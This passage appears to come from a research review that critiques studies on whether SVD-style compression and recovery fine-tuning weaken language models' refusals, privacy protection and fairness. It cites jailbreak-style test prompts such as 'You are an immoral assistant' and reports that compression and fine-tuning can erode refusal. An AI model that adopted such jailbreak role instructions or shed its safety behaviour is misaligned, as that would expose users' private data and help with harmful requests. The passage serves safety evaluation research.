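| SVD, k = 50 | 0.1%, 56.6% | 40.8%, 29.2% | 18.3%, 29.5% |
| FWSVD, k = 70 | 0.0%, 26.3% | 48.3%, 13.3% | 32.2%, 34.3% |
| FWSVD, k = 50 | 0.1%, 49.2% | 27.4%, 25.1% | 18.3%, 29.5% |
| BASEL, k = 70 | 0.0%, 42.0% | 8.9%, 21.4% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
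| BASEL, k = 50 | 0.3%, 42.4% | 2.3%, 27.3% | 1.5%, 32.6% |

Leakage rose sharply in the zero-shot and protected settings, with every method and at both compression levels. Asante and colleagues conclude that factorization disrupts the mechanisms that let a model refuse, but their refusal rates only partly support this.

In the zero-shot setting, the uncompressed model refused only 2.4% of the time, but leakage rose by 21 to 51 points after compression. Lost refusals can therefore account for at most 2.4 points of the rise. Most of the new leaks must have replaced replies that neither refused nor leaked, which made up more than 90% of the original replies. One possible reason is that the details were already in the conversation, and a damaged model may still be able to copy text from its prompt.

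Results in the protected setting were mixed. With plain SVD at k = 70, leakage rose by 20 points while refusals stayed almost the same. With BASEL at the same k, refusals fell by 40 points and leakage rose by 18, as one would expect if compression had destroyed refusals. But a base model that refuses after seeing examples of refusal may only be imitating them, so compression could have weakened that imitation rather than the model's safety.

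Leakage in the attack setting fell by 0.92 to 4.06 percentage points at k = 50. Asante and colleagues suggest that compression also damaged the model's ability to follow examples, including bad ones. However, the changes are small, and leakage rose by 0.8 points with FWSVD at k = 70. The published results for SVD and FWSVD at k = 50 are identical in this setting, which may be a copying error.

A separate test used the Enron emails, a public collection of real company emails that probably appears in the training data of many models. The models were given the text before an email address and had to reproduce the address. Leakage fell from 4.0% to below 0.8% in every compressed LLaMA model, and from 0.44% to nearly zero in Qwen. Asante and colleagues attribute the drop to compressed models having less capacity to store exact sequences.

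In this test, the original Qwen declined to give any address on 5.3% of prompts, and the compressed versions declined on about 0.1%. But the compressed versions leaked less than the original, so counting refusals alone would have been misleading about the harm.

The LLaMA baseline in this test has another problem. The figures given for the uncompressed 13B base model match, after rounding, those that Asante and colleagues report elsewhere for a version fine-tuned on math. For the plain base model, they report a leakage rate of only 1.9%. The compressed models all leaked less than 1.9%, but it is unclear whether they had also been trained on math.

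### Moral judgments and perturbed inputs

In the ethics test, the models classified described actions as wrong or not wrong. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2 13B Base got 52.9% right, which is close to chance if both answers are equally common. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 42% at k = 70, and to about 13% at k = 50 with all three methods. Asante and colleagues report a drop of up to 40%, by which they mean percentage points.

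A loss of moral knowledge alone would leave a model guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy on a question with two answers, so it doesn't explain an accuracy of 13%. Reversing the answers of a model that was wrong 87% of the time would make it 87% accurate. The scoring may have counted unusable replies as errors, although the stated rule is to exclude replies without a definite answer.

A strong preference for one answer could also be the cause. Shao and colleagues found such a preference in a compressed Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.41 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. But a preference like this would produce 13% only if one answer were correct far more often than the other.

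The compressed models did much better when the prompt included examples. At k = 50, their accuracy was between 51% and 59%, compared with 63% for the original. At k = 70, it rose to 65% with SVD and 77% with FWSVD. Compression therefore preserved much of the ability to classify these actions, and the zero-shot scores probably reflect trouble with the task format.

The robustness results have a similar weakness. Asante and colleagues reworded classification tasks to induce mistakes and measured how far accuracy fell. The drop was often smaller in compressed models. In Qwen, it shrank from 22–63 points to 0–2 points at k = 50. But they report only the drop, not the compressed models' accuracy on the original wording. A model that guesses on both versions also shows no drop, so the apparent gain in robustness may come from lost capability.

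They offer another explanation based on the condition number, the largest singular value of a matrix divided by the smallest. A lower condition number limits how much a small change in the input can grow. Truncation lowers it from 10 to 2 in the small matrix above, if the deleted pattern is left out of the calculation. This could make a working model more stable, but it doesn't show that these models still worked. The altered inputs also weren't harmful requests, so greater robustness to them is only weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

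Most methods made the models less fair. Asante and colleagues had the models predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then compared the predictions across groups. Plain SVD at k = 50 raised the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 0.01 to 2.17 percentage points, while with BASEL the gap was 0.02.

### Do lost safety directions explain the results?

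Asante and colleagues add a theoretical explanation that starts from the refusal direction. Call it v, and write it in terms of a matrix's output directions:

v = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …

After truncation to rank r, the matrix can write only along the first r output directions. The part of v that it can't write has the squared length

λ²ᵣ₊₁ + λ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

This sum can only grow as r gets smaller, so stronger compression may leave the model less able to produce v. They conclude that factorization can limit a model's ability to refuse.

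The algebra is correct, but it applies to every direction in the model, including those for grammar and arithmetic. If v were spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, cutting the matrix to rank 1,024 would halve its length, as it would for any other evenly spread vector. Predicting that refusal suffers more than capability requires showing that v depends on weak patterns more than other useful vectors do. Asante and colleagues didn't measure v or the λ values in any model.

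The argument also applies to only one matrix at a time. Llama-2-7B has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream, where the refusal direction v lies, and truncation deletes different output directions from each. If one matrix can no longer write part of v, another may still write it.

The choice of model is also a problem, because the compressed LLaMA was a base model without safety training. It may never have had much of a refusal mechanism to lose, which fits its zero-shot refusal rate of 2.4% before compression.

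### Does safety training use the weak patterns?

The theory would be more convincing if safety training mainly changed the patterns that truncation deletes. The closest evidence comes from *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which tests BERT, a small early model that classifies text and doesn't write replies. They divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning on BoolQ.

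Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works largely through small singular values, and suggest that removing them from a chat model could erase its safety training.

This is a reason to test chat models, but only the model that lost its weak patterns before fine-tuning could adapt to their removal during training, so the comparison measures more than where fine-tuning stores its changes. The ability that fell was also an ordinary benchmark skill. If truncation erases everything a model learned in fine-tuning, instruction following should suffer along with refusal, and a capability test could reveal the damage.

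Small singular values can matter even without fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the MLP matrices of the language model Pythia raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle groups. Plain truncation of these matrices would therefore also worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, so the damage might be noticed.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the directions changed by a small safety-training update with the strongest 4 to 20 directions of the original weights. It finds almost no overlap as long as the comparison uses no more directions than the rank of the update. But compressed matrices usually keep hundreds or thousands of directions, so safety could lie outside the top 20 and still survive compression. Random directions also overlap very little in such large spaces, with a typical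 cosine similarity of around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

### Compressed chat models without refusal tests

*Decomposed Trust* doesn't test whether a compressed chat model still refuses harmful requests, which is the most important question for deployment. A model can judge that an action is wrong and still help with it.

Researchers have compressed chat models with SVD, but they tested abilities other than refusal. Wang and colleagues compressed Vicuna-7B by 20% and reported only perplexity on WikiText-2, which was 6.78 with SVD-LLM and 18,644 with plain SVD. Low perplexity on encyclopedia text, the same kind of text they used for calibration, is weak evidence about whether the model refuses to help with a crime.

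Shao and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU-Pro. Most compressed versions of the Llama model lost their math ability early, while instruction following and knowledge fell less but still substantially. It isn't known whether refusal also weakened.

Other recent work on SVD compression also doesn't measure refusal. *AA-SVD* (2026) compares methods on perplexity and commonsense questions, and Thoma and colleagues report perplexity and accuracy without examples. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) encourages people who deploy compressed models to check their safety. Chhabra and Khalili measured refusal in chat models compressed with pruning and quantization, not low-rank factorization.

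Anyone who tests refusal after low-rank factorization will have to deal with broken text. *AA-SVD* describes models compressed with ASVD and SVD-LLM as essentially degenerate when 40% of the parameters remain. In the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASVD model scored at about chance level even with 80% of the parameters kept. The first tests should therefore use light compression and methods that leave the model able to write coherently.

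### Recovery training as a second cause

Many pipelines fine-tune the model after truncation. Wang and colleagues also tested SVD-LLM with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices, and *SAES-SVD* (2026) lists SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD as methods that rely on fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues exclude such steps from their main comparison. One of the excluded steps is named after Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions with answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself, so if a factorized and fine-tuned model refuses less, either step could be responsible.

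At compression of 40% or more, SVD-LLM also recalculates one of the two thin matrices in each pair to keep the layer's output on the calibration text close to that of the original weights. This update doesn't train on answers, so it shouldn't teach the model to comply, but it repairs only what the calibration text uses.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, Asante and colleagues trained uncompressed LLaMA-2 models on math or programming. For the jailbreak test, they asked the models to classify immoral actions after instructions such as "You are an immoral assistant." For the second set of results, they used the Enron test and measured how often the model declined to give any email address.

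| Model | Immoral acts judged acceptable: original, math, programming | Email requests refused: original, math, programming |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 10.2%, 91.8%, 32.2% | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% |
| 13B Base | 22.3%, 31.1%, 42.2% | 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.3% |
| 7B Chat | 45.1%, 99.4%, 89.9% | 77.1%, 33.6%, 59.4% |
| 13B Chat | 38.3%, 90.1%, 84.1% | 58.1%, 36.0%, 46.1% |

Math training without compression raised the share of immoral acts that the 7B base model judged acceptable from 10.2% to 91.8%. However, the measure is flawed because one of the jailbreak instructions tells the model to treat every reaction as not wrong. A model that follows instructions well therefore gets a bad score, as does one that always gives the same answer. This may be why the original chat models did worse than the base models.

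The email refusals are closer to the behavior in question. Math training cut them by more than half in the 7B chat model and by over a third in the 13B chat model. Leakage rose but stayed below 1%, so most of the answers that replaced refusals didn't expose a real address. The base models hardly refused before or after training, so they are again poor subjects for measuring how compression affects refusal.

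Separating the effect of truncation from that of recovery training requires four versions of the same chat model: the original and the factorized model, each before and after the same recovery training. Suppose the original refuses 95% of harmful requests before recovery training and 65% after it, while the factorized model refuses 60% after it. Most of the drop would then come from the training. If the factorized model already refused only 60% before recovery training, and gave coherent answers to the requests it no longer refused, truncation alone would be enough to cause the loss.
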